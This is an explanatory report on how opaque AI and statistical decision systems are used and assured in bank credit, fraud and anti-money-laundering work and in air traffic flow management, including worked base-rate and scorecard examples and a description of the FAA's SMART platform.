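# Opaque AI decision systems in banking, air traffic control and education, and how their safety is assured

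## What makes a decision system opaque, and what assurance means

Banks, air traffic services and schools use computer models to judge loan applications, stop suspicious payments, order aircraft for landing and mark essays, all work that staff once did unaided. Many of these models learn their rules from past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and the people affected by a decision can rarely find out how it was made. Researchers call this opacity. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. Opacity makes assurance harder, but how much harder depends on who cannot find out how the system works, and why they cannot.

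### From input data to outcome

Suppose a customer tries to pay £400 to an online shop at two in the morning. The bank's software collects the input data: the amount, the shop, the device, the hour and the customer's recent payments. A model turns these into a score from 0 to 1,000 for how closely the payment resembles past fraud. The threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes, is 900, and the bank holds any payment that reaches it. This payment scores 930, so the software holds it and passes it to a fraud analyst. The analyst looks through the account, perhaps telephones the customer, and then releases or blocks the payment, which is the outcome. The bank also keeps a record, which in a well-run system contains the inputs, the score, the model version, and what the analyst did and why.

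A decision system is the model plus the rules, thresholds and people that turn its output into an outcome. The bank is the deployer, the institution that uses the system. The supplier, which built the model, is often a different firm. The analyst is the operator, and the customer is the affected person. An air traffic service has a similar system when software predicts landing times and proposes an order of arrival that a controller accepts or changes. An exam board also has one when a program scores essays and sends those near a grade boundary to a human marker.

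US bank regulators define the model itself more narrowly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as fixed rules not based on such theory. Under this definition, the fraud score comes from a model, but the rule "hold everything from 900 up" might not count as one, even though it determines how many customers have their payments held. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misuses it, which is a good reason to examine the whole chain and not only the model.

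The models in such chains differ in their output. Predictive models, such as the fraud model, classify or score a case. Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce text, which may contain a recommendation or a decision. Agentic AI plans steps and carries them out through other software with limited human input. For example, it might release a held payment and then write to the customer. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) count all three as algorithmic decision-making. "Agentic" is the loosest of these labels. People apply it to anything from a basic chat assistant to a complex autonomous workflow, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Lost in Definition*.

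The labels determine which guidance applies. The Federal Reserve leaves generative and agentic AI out of its model guidance. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate framework for them. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", which has been the US executive branch's term for AI since an executive order of September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026).

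### Four sources of opacity

In 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and later writers still build on her classification. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises the three as intentional corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that machine learning produces at scale. Burrell separated them because each calls for a different remedy.

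Secrecy can make a system opaque, as when a supplier sells a bank a credit-scoring model but withholds the code. The Federal Reserve notes that banks might not receive the code, data or methodology they would have for a model built in-house. Deployers and suppliers usually justify secrecy by saying that disclosure would give away trade secrets or let applicants game the system to win outcomes they do not merit. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both worries can be real, but argue that regulators should not take them at face value, because secrecy also hides bias, inefficiency and corner-cutting.

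Even if every supplier published everything about its system, some users would still lack the expertise to understand it. An air traffic controller could have the complete documentation of an arrival-sequencing tool and still be unable to follow the mathematics in it.

A system can also be too complex for experts to follow. The developers of an essay-marking model may be unable to trace why one essay received a 4 and another a 5, because each mark depends on an enormous number of learned weights acting together. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that some people are competent to understand such a machine in principle but cannot do so in practice, because nobody can work through that many connections.

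In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman gives a very similar list, with remedies. He says a court order can deal with secrecy, and that courts and governments already call in experts when a system is merely hard to understand. For models that are opaque by nature, he sees less comfortable choices: invent new kinds of explanation, accept that some decisions have none, or keep machines out of those decisions.

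Burrell's three sources of opacity all concern how a system works. People may also not know that a system was used at all, as when a student assumes that a teacher marked an essay that software scored. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) gives indirect evidence of how common this may be. In a nationally representative survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 24% had heard of AI tools that assess how likely a person is to repay a loan. Although the survey did not ask whether respondents knew that a lender had scored them, someone who has never heard of such tools is unlikely to suspect one after being refused a loan. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects this ignorance with due process, because people who receive no notice have no opportunity to challenge the decision.

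Deployers can be in the same position. PYMNTS, drawing on a law firm's analysis of the OCC framework, reports that a vendor could add AI features to an old product without the bank noticing the new risks.

Whether a system is opaque therefore depends on the person. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) defines opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and uses the term "shallow opacity" for systems that are opaque only to the people subject to their decisions. The same credit model can be opaque to the applicant because she does not know it exists, to the loan officer because he cannot read it, to the bank because the supplier withholds it, and to the supplier's engineers because it is too complex. Publishing the code would help the bank's specialists but do almost nothing for the applicant.

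### Scores, thresholds and base rates

People can establish quite a lot about a system without looking inside it if they count its errors. Suppose customers make 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1% (the base rate) are fraudulent. The system catches 95% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
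| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The 9,990 honest payments in the "flagged" column are false positives: cases that the system flagged and that lack the property it was looking for. Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts are right, about 9%. In general form:

share of alerts that are right = (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

Most alerts are false because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so 1% of the honest payments is more than ten times as many as 95% of the fraudulent ones. This surprises people because both percentages sound good. It also matters which figure a supplier quotes, because the same system has a false positive rate of 1% while 91% of its alerts are false. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because the system classifies 99.0% of payments correctly, and a system that never flagged anything would be correct for 99.9%.

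Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that with a higher threshold the system catches only 80% of fraud but flags just 0.1% of honest payments. It then raises 800 true alerts and 999 false ones, so 44% of alerts are right, and it misses 200 frauds instead of 50. Whether to accept 150 more missed frauds in order to interrupt about 9,000 fewer customers is a judgement about who should bear the harm from each kind of error, and a bank can make it without changing the model.

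The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate of fraud. If 1% of payments were fraudulent and the threshold were unchanged, there would be 9,500 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, so 49% would be correct. A supplier that tests its product on a sample rich in fraud will therefore report far more dependable alerts than a bank with little fraud will see. Similarly, when fewer students cheat, a larger share of the flags from cheating-detection software fall on honest students.

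None of this required access to the model's weights, which supports Cofone and Strandburg's view that writers often overstate technical opacity. They argue that deployers can disclose error rates, both overall and by group, without exposing trade secrets or helping anyone game the system, and they would use those figures to trigger closer scrutiny. But the counts depend on someone finding out afterwards which payments were fraudulent, and they describe the system over many cases without giving a reason for any one decision. Chesterman contrasts medicine, where regulators approve a drug on the strength of clinical trials even if nobody quite knows how it works, with legal decisions, which call for an individual assessment of each case.

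### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Engineers check a system through verification and validation. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. If the fraud system's specification is "score every card payment within 200 milliseconds and hold those at 900 or above", testers can verify the system without checking whether the held payments are fraudulent. Validation is checking that the system is fit for its intended use. The fraud system must currently stop enough fraud among this bank's customers without raising more false alerts than the bank and its customers can tolerate. A system can pass verification and fail validation, for example when the software correctly applies a model trained on another country's payments.

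Developers use learned models because nobody can write down exactly what a fraudulent payment or a good essay looks like. The specification is therefore incomplete for the very judgment the model has to make, and assurance depends more on validation and on the data. Bankers also use "validation" more broadly than engineers do. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, it covers a model's design and construction as well as its performance, so a bank's validators do some of what an engineer would call verification.

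Test results provide assurance only when someone connects them to a claim. An assurance case is a written, structured argument that uses evidence such as test results to support the claim that a system is acceptable in a stated setting. When the claim concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case. For the fraud system, the top claim might be that it is acceptable for holding card payments at this bank. Narrower claims would support this one, each with its own evidence: that the system catches 95% of fraud (a test on last quarter's payments), that analysts release wrongly held payments within an hour (their logs), and that the bank will notice if fraudsters change their methods (a monitoring plan).

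This form of argument lets a critic see which claim rests on weak evidence. The 95% figure, for instance, can only refer to fraud that the bank eventually discovered. A well-structured argument does not fix this weakness, and a reviewer who checks only the structure will miss it. An opaque model can pass on measured outcomes alone if the top claim is about outcomes. The same evidence would not support a claim that every customer affected by a hold can learn the reason for it.

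### Where the three sectors differ

A more complex system is not necessarily a riskier one. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) relates an OCC example in which a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions might pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Examiners may consider, among other factors, how consequential and how reversible an action is. Comparing whole sectors also requires considering who bears the harm, whether errors come to light, and how many comparable cases there are to learn from.

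| | Banking | Air traffic control | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Borrowers and account holders; the bank itself for missed fraud and bad loans | Passengers and crew | Students |
| Severity and reversibility | Mostly financial; a bank can release a payment, but a missed house purchase is gone | From minor delay to irreversible loss of life | A board can correct a mark, often after a university has filled the place |
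| Does the error show? | Missed fraud usually; a wrongful refusal hardly ever | Usually, because services record and investigate near misses | Seldom, unless someone marks the work again |
| Comparable cases | Millions of payments, many loans | Many flights, very few accidents | Many scripts in a national exam, few in one school |

The sectors differ most in how visible their errors are. When two aircraft come closer than the required minimum distance, which controllers call a loss of separation, surveillance equipment records it, and the service can learn from it even though nobody was hurt. A wrongly refused loan usually goes undetected because the applicant goes elsewhere and the bank never sees whether she would have repaid. Honest payments held up by mistake fall in between, because the customer tends to complain. An essay mark is usually checked against another marker's opinion, so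 even a thorough review may end in disagreement rather than proof of an error.

A large number of cases helps to measure a system's performance only where the outcomes can be observed. A bank with 1,000 known frauds can estimate a catch rate of 95% to within about one and a half percentage points. An air traffic service has too few accidents to make a similar estimate, and its safety targets are too strict to confirm by waiting for an accident. An exam board may have tens of thousands of scripts, but next year's paper will have different questions, so results from those scripts may not apply to it.

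How hard a deployer looks for errors depends partly on who bears the harm. A bank loses money on the bad loans it grants but only a little interest on the good ones it refuses, so it has more reason to look for bad loans it granted. Where errors fall strongly in one direction, Cofone and Strandburg would presume in favour of further disclosure unless the deployer can justify the pattern.

Regulators also step in at different times. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration generally takes part early in the development of an aircraft safety system, while the road vehicle regulator more often gets involved near the end. In lower-risk sectors, demonstrations and testimonials are commonly accepted as grounds for confidence. The report argues that manufacturers of safety-critical systems should show that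 a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of relying on investigations after accidents. This argument is about physical safety, but it also applies to banking and education. Trusting a system until it fails can work only if somebody notices the failure, and wrongly refusing a loan or mismarking a student's work seldom causes the kind of visible accident that leads to an investigation.

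## How banks decide on credit, fraud and accounts

Banks score people when they apply for a loan, when they pay by card and, less visibly, for as long as they hold an account. In each case the bank compares a model's score with a threshold. The cases differ in how much the bank later learns about its mistakes and how much it is allowed to tell the customer.

### From loan application to answer

When a customer applies online for a personal loan, the lender gets her existing debts, missed payments and recent applications from a credit bureau, a company that pools repayment records from many lenders. If she agrees, the lender also reads a year of transactions from her bank account. Software then condenses this data into features, the measured variables a model uses. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) gives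 typical features for twelve months of account activity: average income, how much it fluctuates, regular commitments, how often the account is overdrawn, and what remains each month after essential spending.

A model then turns the features into a probability of default, the estimated chance that she will fall seriously behind on the loan. The traditional model is a logistic scorecard:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

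p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the features, the b's are weights that the lender estimated from past loans, and p is the probability of default. The second line converts any value of z into a number between 0 and 1. An invented scorecard with only two features might be:

z = −3.59 + 0.16 × (months overdrawn in the past year) + 2 × (share of income spent on debts)

An applicant who was overdrawn in two months and spends 30% of her income on debts has z = −2.67, so p is 6.5%. With a third overdrawn month, z rises to −2.51 and p to 7.5%. Anyone who has the weights can work out that change by hand.

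Boosted trees replace the weighted sum with hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they were overdrawn in more than two months and whether they have savings, and then adds or subtracts a small amount from z. The training software builds the trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors that remain. Trees can pick up combinations that a simple weighted sum misses, for example that uneven income is a warning sign mainly in people without savings. However, no single weight shows how much a third overdrawn month counts against an applicant, because the effect depends on the rest of her file.

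The lender still has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose it earns £300 on a loan that the customer repays, after funding and running costs, and loses £4,000 on a default:

expected profit = (1 − p) × 300 − p × 4,000

The lender's expected gain is zero at p = 300 ÷ 4,300, or about 7%. Lenders usually call this threshold the cut-off. At 6.5% the lender expects to gain £20.50 and approves the loan. At 7.5% it expects to lose £22.50 and refuses. The third overdrawn month changes the decision, although the two applicants are almost equally risky. Of 1,000 people at 7.5%, 925 would repay, but the lender refuses all 1,000 because it cannot tell which 75 would not.

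The cut-off moves with the price. If the lender charges more and earns £350 on a repaid loan, break-even rises to 8.0% and the applicant at 7.5% becomes worth accepting. Many lenders therefore set the interest rate by risk, although a higher rate also makes the loan harder to repay. Cut-offs differ widely between products for the same reason. In Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, the profit formula for microloans leaves out funding and running costs, and it leads to this rule:

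break-even p = i ÷ ((1 + i) × L)

where i is the interest rate on the loan and L is the share of the debt that the lender loses on a default. At their assumed average interest of 17.33%, a lender that recovers nothing breaks even at 14.8%, and one that recovers half breaks even at 29.5%.

Lenders often set two cut-offs and refer applicants who score between them to a loan officer, who may ask for payslips or check an odd entry. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops on AI with 13 banks between May and August 2025. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), AI models supported human decisions on credit except for small retail loans, which the banks often automated. The banks disagreed about what a "human in the loop" does, and at some of them the phrase meant only that staff would explain the decision if the customer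 asked.

### Who gains from better prediction

The strongest argument for richer data and more flexible models is that they could help people with a "thin file", who have too little borrowing history for a conventional score. These people may have paid their rent on time for years without a credit bureau recording it. International Banker quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who said in July 2026 that AI could widen access for customers with poor or no credit history but enough cash flow to repay. It also quotes the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, as saying that non-traditional data can significantly improve default prediction, especially among underserved groups. *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Bowman would also let banks choose their own uses of the technology.

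Better prediction widens access to credit mainly among people whom lenders had been refusing for lack of information. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose expected default rate is above 7%. If it knows only that 10% of a group with thin credit files default, it refuses them all. If bank-account data let it separate the group into one half that defaults at 4% and another at 16%, it can lend to the first half at a profit. Better data can also reduce access. A lender that knows only that another group defaults at an average of 5% accepts everyone in it, but if better data separate that group into halves at 2% and 8%, half of its members lose their access to credit. Pedro Machado of the ECB's supervisory board warned in a speech, *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), that historical retail credit data may embed structural biases, which can lead a bank to misprice its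 risk and treat customers unfairly.

Italy provides evidence about real borrowers, though for firms and not households. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, a BIS working paper by Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025), examines how AI in credit scoring changed the treatment of a bank's long-standing customers. It identifies "AI banks" from a 2022 Bank of Italy survey. A bank counted if it had started or planned fintech investments and named "Integration of the evaluation of borrowers' creditworthiness" among the purposes and "Big data and artificial intelligence" among the technologies. Banks also gave the year of first adoption. Nine of 124 banks qualified at the start of 2019, and 14 of 117 at the end of 2020.

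The researchers matched these answers with quarterly loan records for 170,645 firms that each borrowed from at least two banks. This let them compare the credit a firm got from an AI bank with the credit it got from another bank in the same quarter, so a change in the firm's financial health or need for money could not explain the difference.

In 2019, before the pandemic, long-standing customers got less new credit and paid higher rates. Economists attribute this to the difficulty of leaving a bank that knows the firm better than its rivals do. AI banks took less advantage of this difficulty. For a relationship of the same length, their term loans to a firm grew by at least 1.2% more. In 2020, the other banks became more generous to long-standing customers, increasing loan volumes by 1.36% and cutting interest rates by 0.09 percentage points. AI banks did not change their lending significantly,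 and by then the two groups offered similar terms. That year, moving from a fairly short to a fairly long relationship was associated with a 5% rise in a firm's term loans, but only a 2% rise if an AI bank was its main lender and supplied half of its credit.

Borrowers from banks that used AI scoring got better terms in ordinary times, but less of the extra help that a familiar bank gives in a crisis. How much of this the scoring caused is less certain. Gambacorta and colleagues had to assume that a bank used AI on all its loans once it had invested in the technology. There were also so few AI banks that some other feature of how they treat long-standing customers could explain part of the result. The study measured the amount and price of credit, so it does not show whether AI banks predicted defaults better or refused fewer firms that would have repaid.

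### The loans that nobody made

A lender does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. This distorts the model, because the training data include few people of the kind the lender usually refuses. It also distorts the test of the model, because a sample of accepted borrowers leaves out most of the difficult cases.

The second distortion can be very large. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the bad rate among loans that a scorecard would approve was about 1.4% when measured on previously accepted borrowers and about 21% when measured on a representative sample of applicants.

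A lender can measure the gap directly if it approves some applicants at random. Monedo, an online lender that employed three of the paper's authors at the time, did this with 1,967 microloans in Spain. Of these, 66% went bad, meaning the customer was at least three months behind, against 39% of the loans Monedo approved in its normal way, so its scorecard was clearly useful. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. If the mix of applicants stayed the same, these figures imply that roughly 16% to 27% of the people it refused would have repaid.

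Such experiments are rare because they cost money. Monedo's random approvals produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have. A lender can absorb those losses when each loan is a few hundred euros, but a mortgage lender would be unlikely to try it.

Most lenders that address the problem use reject inference instead, which means estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants and adding them to the training data, or reweighting the accepted borrowers to resemble all applicants. Every version needs an assumption about people whom the lender never observed. A common one is that the features on file explain the earlier decisions completely:

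P(accepted | features, outcome) = P(accepted | features)

If this holds, a refused applicant and an accepted one with the same features are equally likely to repay. The assumption fails when a loan officer overrules the scorecard because of something missing from the data, such as a court judgment for debt. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) similarly describes augmentation, a simple technique, as treating the probability of default as independent of whether the lender accepted the loan.

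Kozodoi and colleagues tried several methods on Monedo's data and used the random approvals to check those methods. They measured performance partly by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect).

| Method | Main assumption | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | Accepted borrowers are representative enough | 0.798 |
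| Label all refused applicants as bad | Every refusal was right | 0.668 |
| Hard cut-off | The existing model also predicts correctly for refused applicants | 0.803 |
| Parcelling | The lender knows how much riskier refused applicants are in each score band | 0.804 |
| Two-step Heckman model | A joint statistical model of acceptance and default captures the unrecorded reasons | 0.803 |
| Reweighting | Recorded features explain past decisions | 0.804 |
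| Bias-aware self-learning (the paper's own method) | A simpler model is right where it is most confident | 0.817 |

Assuming that every refusal was right does serious damage, and most of the other corrections barely help. The authors call reject inference a difficult problem with modest potential. They had much more success correcting the test. Their Bayesian evaluation fills in the missing outcomes many times at random, using probabilities from an existing score, and averages the results. This cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. However, Monedo's customers were unusually risky, and in the simulations the training problem shrank as lenders accepted more of their applicants, so a bank that refuses few people has less to gain.

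A lender can also check its decisions by buying credit bureau records that show how refused applicants later repaid loans from competitors, although *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* notes that this is unrealistic for some institutions. The records also lack repayment data for applicants whom every lender refused, the group for which it matters most.

### Card fraud and money-laundering alerts

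With card payments, the bank learns much sooner whether its decision was right, because the customer can confirm a held payment or dispute a fraudulent one. The bank can use her reply as a label to train the next version of the model. Many of the model's features compare the payment with her other payments to detect, for example, several purchases within minutes, or purchases at two shops too far apart for one person to have visited both in the time between.

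The 13 banks in the ECB workshops reported using established methods such as gradient-boosted trees, and none used generative AI to detect fraud. Their models raise alerts in real time for investigators to follow up, but at some banks a person becomes involved only afterwards, for example when a customer complains. The banks reported lower losses and fewer false positives, though these are their own accounts. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) say in *AI's impact on banking* that banks still find it hard to put a financial figure on the benefits of AI.

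Money laundering is harder to score than card fraud because the customer wants the payment to go through and nobody disputes it. Banks look for patterns that suggest an attempt to hide where money came from, such as repeated cash deposits just below a reporting limit, or an account that receives many transfers and empties within hours. Some alerts come from fixed rules based on such patterns, and others from models that flag behaviour unlike that of similar customers. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, lists identity checks, anomaly detection and risk profiling among banks' uses of AI in this area (EBA, 2025).

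An analyst reviews the alert and closes it or passes it to an investigator, who may ask the customer for documents. If the suspicion remains, the bank sends a report to the national financial intelligence unit, a public body that collects such reports for the police and prosecutors. The bank seldom learns the outcome. A model trained on the bank's past cases therefore mostly learns which customers its analysts chose to report, rather than which ones laundered money. If analysts were too quick to suspect a certain kind of business, the model will reproduce their habit and be scored as accurate for doing so when tested against the same analysts' decisions. Since launderers are rare, most alerts will also concern innocent people, as in the earlier fraud example.

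### Closed accounts and the duty of silence

Closing an account is a separate decision, and often a commercial one. A bank may close an account after several suspicion reports or a failed identity check, or because watching a risky customer costs more than the account brings in. An alert does not oblige the bank to close the account. But each alert adds to the cost of keeping the customer and to the bank's fear of a penalty, so repeated false alerts can lead it to close an honest person's account.

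The customer usually receives a short letter with no useful reason, partly because the law limits what a bank can tell her. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported that transaction. EU law bars banks from telling a customer that they have sent or will send a report, or that they are analysing her for possible money laundering. In the UK, bank staff commit a criminal offence if they disclose a report and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. Lawyers call such disclosures "tipping off", and the bans are meant to stop a suspect from moving the money or destroying evidence.

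These laws protect the report and the inquiry around it, but banks also have a reason not to explain the many closures that involve neither. If a bank explained every closure except the ones that followed a report, a customer who received no explanation could infer that the bank had reported her. Sending every customer the same letter, without reasons, avoids this. Banks also fear that detailed reasons would teach fraudsters which behaviour to avoid.

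Better modelling cannot remove the opacity that an account holder in this position faces. Even if the bank used a fixed rule that any clerk could explain in one sentence, the clerk would still have to withhold it. The account holder also cannot correct a mistake, because she cannot know, for example, that the bank misread the proceeds of a car sale as suspicious cash. A refused borrower is better placed, since many legal systems entitle her to some explanation.

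### How many banks use AI for these decisions

Adoption figures vary widely, mainly because surveys count different things. Machado reported in February 2026 that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision used AI in some form, including coding assistants and document search. Far fewer used it for credit scoring or fraud detection. Ten of the banks in the ECB workshops used AI for credit scoring, which the ECB says is about 67% of all large supervised banks with such a system in production. Ten used it for fraud detection, or about 26% of the corresponding total. The totals are therefore roughly 15 banks for credit scoring and 38 for fraud detection. The underlying data for 2024 covered 110 banks, according to Singh and colleagues, so about one large bank in seven used AI to score credit and about one in three used it to detect fraud.

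Far more than one bank in seven uses statistics to refuse loans. Singh and colleagues note that it was still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. A bank could therefore reject thousands of applicants with a logistic regression scorecard and report that it uses no AI in credit scoring, even though applicants would find its decisions no easier to understand than those of a bank that reports using AI.

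The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives higher figures, 58% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. But the survey covers financial technology firms as well as banks, its headline figures include pilot projects, and credit risk modelling includes more than decisions on individual loans.

The most commonly cited figure for AI use in UK financial services is 75% of firms. It comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority that also covered insurers and asset managers. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that the sample was 118 firms and that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they deployed. The figure is now old, and the two regulators are working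 on a new survey, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

The EBA sent its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026) to 85 banks in spring 2026 and asked which AI techniques they use for each of several use cases, including credit scoring, transaction monitoring and real-time fraud detection. Banks can tick supervised learning, deep learning, agentic AI and general-purpose AI, among other options. Further questions cover who built the system and where the bank hosts it. The EBA did not ask how many decisions depend on the system. More precise questions would help, because a bank that uses AI to score every application would tick the same box as a bank that uses it to score a few.

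### Tools that drift into the credit file

Such surveys also rely on banks knowing where they use AI. None of the banks in the ECB workshops used generative AI for credit scoring, and they cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. Yet Machado names legal and document analysis among the main areas where banks are deploying it. Loan officers read documents before deciding, so generative AI could still influence their decisions.

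Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes how a clerical tool can come to influence lending. A bank buys software for financial spreading, the routine copying of figures from a borrower's accounts into a standard form. The software then begins to flag borrowers who are close to breaching their loan conditions. Later it drafts passages of the credit memorandum, which the credit committee uses to make its decision. Managers come to rely on the software's warnings, and the bank's risk ratings start to change with its output. By this stage the tool is part of the lending decision, but the bank has not added it to its credit policy or to the list of models it validates.

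The scenario is a lawyer's illustration from corporate lending, without data on how often it happens. It is plausible because no single step looks like adopting a credit model. A committee that reads a generated summary may decide every case itself without learning about a pending lawsuit that the summary left out. An agentic tool could also request missing documents or update the file itself.

This kind of drift affects the evidence a bank holds about its own decisions. With a scorecard, the bank can store the features, weights and probability, and recalculate the result years later. If software drafts a memorandum instead, the bank may hold only the final text, with no record of what the software read or what the loan officer changed. Legal 500 also points out that each automated warning leaves a dated record, which the other side in a later dispute can use to argue that the bank knew about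 the borrower's trouble and did nothing.

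## How automation shapes air traffic control

Air traffic control uses software from the airline's timetable to the last half-minute before a possible collision. Unlike in banking, where software makes many decisions alone, a person acts on nearly all of its output. How well this protects against software mistakes depends on how long the person has to notice them and on what else would catch them.

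### Five layers, from months to seconds

Air traffic services divide airspace into sectors, each handled by one or two controllers. At cruising altitude, controllers using radar normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Five layers of work and software help them do this.

| Layer | Time ahead | Software takes in | Software puts out | Who acts | Method |
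|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow management | Months to about an hour | Schedules, flight plans, weather, capacity | Traffic forecasts, take-off delays, reroutes | Traffic managers and airlines | Rules and optimisation, with some learned forecasts |
| Sector planning | About 20 minutes | Flight plans, radar, wind, aircraft performance | Likely conflicts, order of arrival | Planning controller | Physical models, rules and optimisation |
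| Separation | Minutes | Radar tracks and the controller's entries | Traffic display, checks on a planned instruction | Controller in radio contact | Human judgement with rule-based aids |
| Ground conflict alert | Up to about 2 minutes | Radar positions, heights and speeds | Alarm | The same controller | Rules |
| Airborne collision avoidance | Roughly 15 to 35 seconds | Signals from nearby aircraft | An order to climb or descend | Pilots | Rules, or tables optimised in advance |

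Flow management keeps the number of flights within what sectors and airports can handle. In Europe, when forecast demand for a sector exceeds its capacity, central software gives each flight a take-off slot, broadly in the order the flights had planned to enter the sector. An airline can check a rule like that much more easily than it could check a forecast from a model trained on past traffic.

For sector planning, controllers at the centre for southern England use a tool called iFACTS, which projects each flight up to 18 minutes ahead and marks pairs that may come too close. They can also test an instruction in the software before radioing it to the crew. Near busy airports, other programs search for the landing order that causes the least delay while leaving enough room behind heavy aircraft.

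The ground conflict alert is a simpler program that warns the controller when the earlier layers have failed. It extends each aircraft's current path in a straight line. Suppose two aircraft fly at the same height at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, one heading east and the other north. The northbound aircraft is 20 miles east and 24 miles south of the other. With r as the relative position and v as the relative velocity:

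time to closest approach = −(r · v) ÷ (v · v) = 352 ÷ 128 = 2.75 minutes

At that point the two aircraft would be 2.8 miles apart, and they would break the 5-mile minimum after about 2.4 minutes. Software that predicts positions two minutes ahead would sound the alarm in a little over 20 seconds. The alarm is a false positive if the controller has already told one crew to turn, and it comes late if one aircraft unexpectedly turns towards the other.

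The last safeguard against a collision is TCAS, a system on the aircraft that works independently of ground control. It estimates the time to collision by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed, so two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds. It then tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. (Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in tables that an optimisation program computed beforehand.) Pilots must follow this advice even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed the controller and descended while its TCAS was ordering a climb.

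The automated systems that act closest to a potential collision mostly use fixed rules that engineers can inspect line by line. Learned models are used mainly in planning, where people have hours to correct an error. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses this point to defend its new flow management platform.

### What SMART does

In June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a Boston company, a 12-year contract worth about $875 million for a platform called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) and a larger system that contains it. ASI already sold a similar tool, Flyways AI, to Alaska Airlines and other carriers, whose dispatchers use it to plan routes. Some people doubted that software for dispatchers would scale up to the whole national airspace, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

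The larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, estimates traffic and capacity from flight plans, schedules and live aircraft positions. The Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes it as the new technical backbone of the FAA's national command center, where managers will use it to adjust schedules and routes. SMART uses data from this system to forecast congestion and recommend changes before aircraft depart.

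The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. About 200 data streams feed it, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, as FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports. The magazine Flying adds that the FAA planned to start with traffic at 24,000 feet and above, and that officials hope to forecast conditions up to six months ahead. A typical recommendation is small: Fox News' *AI air traffic system promises fewer flight delays* gives the example of moving a flight five or ten minutes earlier. SMART uses predictive machine learning and no generative AI, according to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

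According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the AI system's output and send scheduling recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to carry them out. CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026) reports that in October the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency would recommend timetable changes to airlines and did not mean to "nationalise" their schedules.

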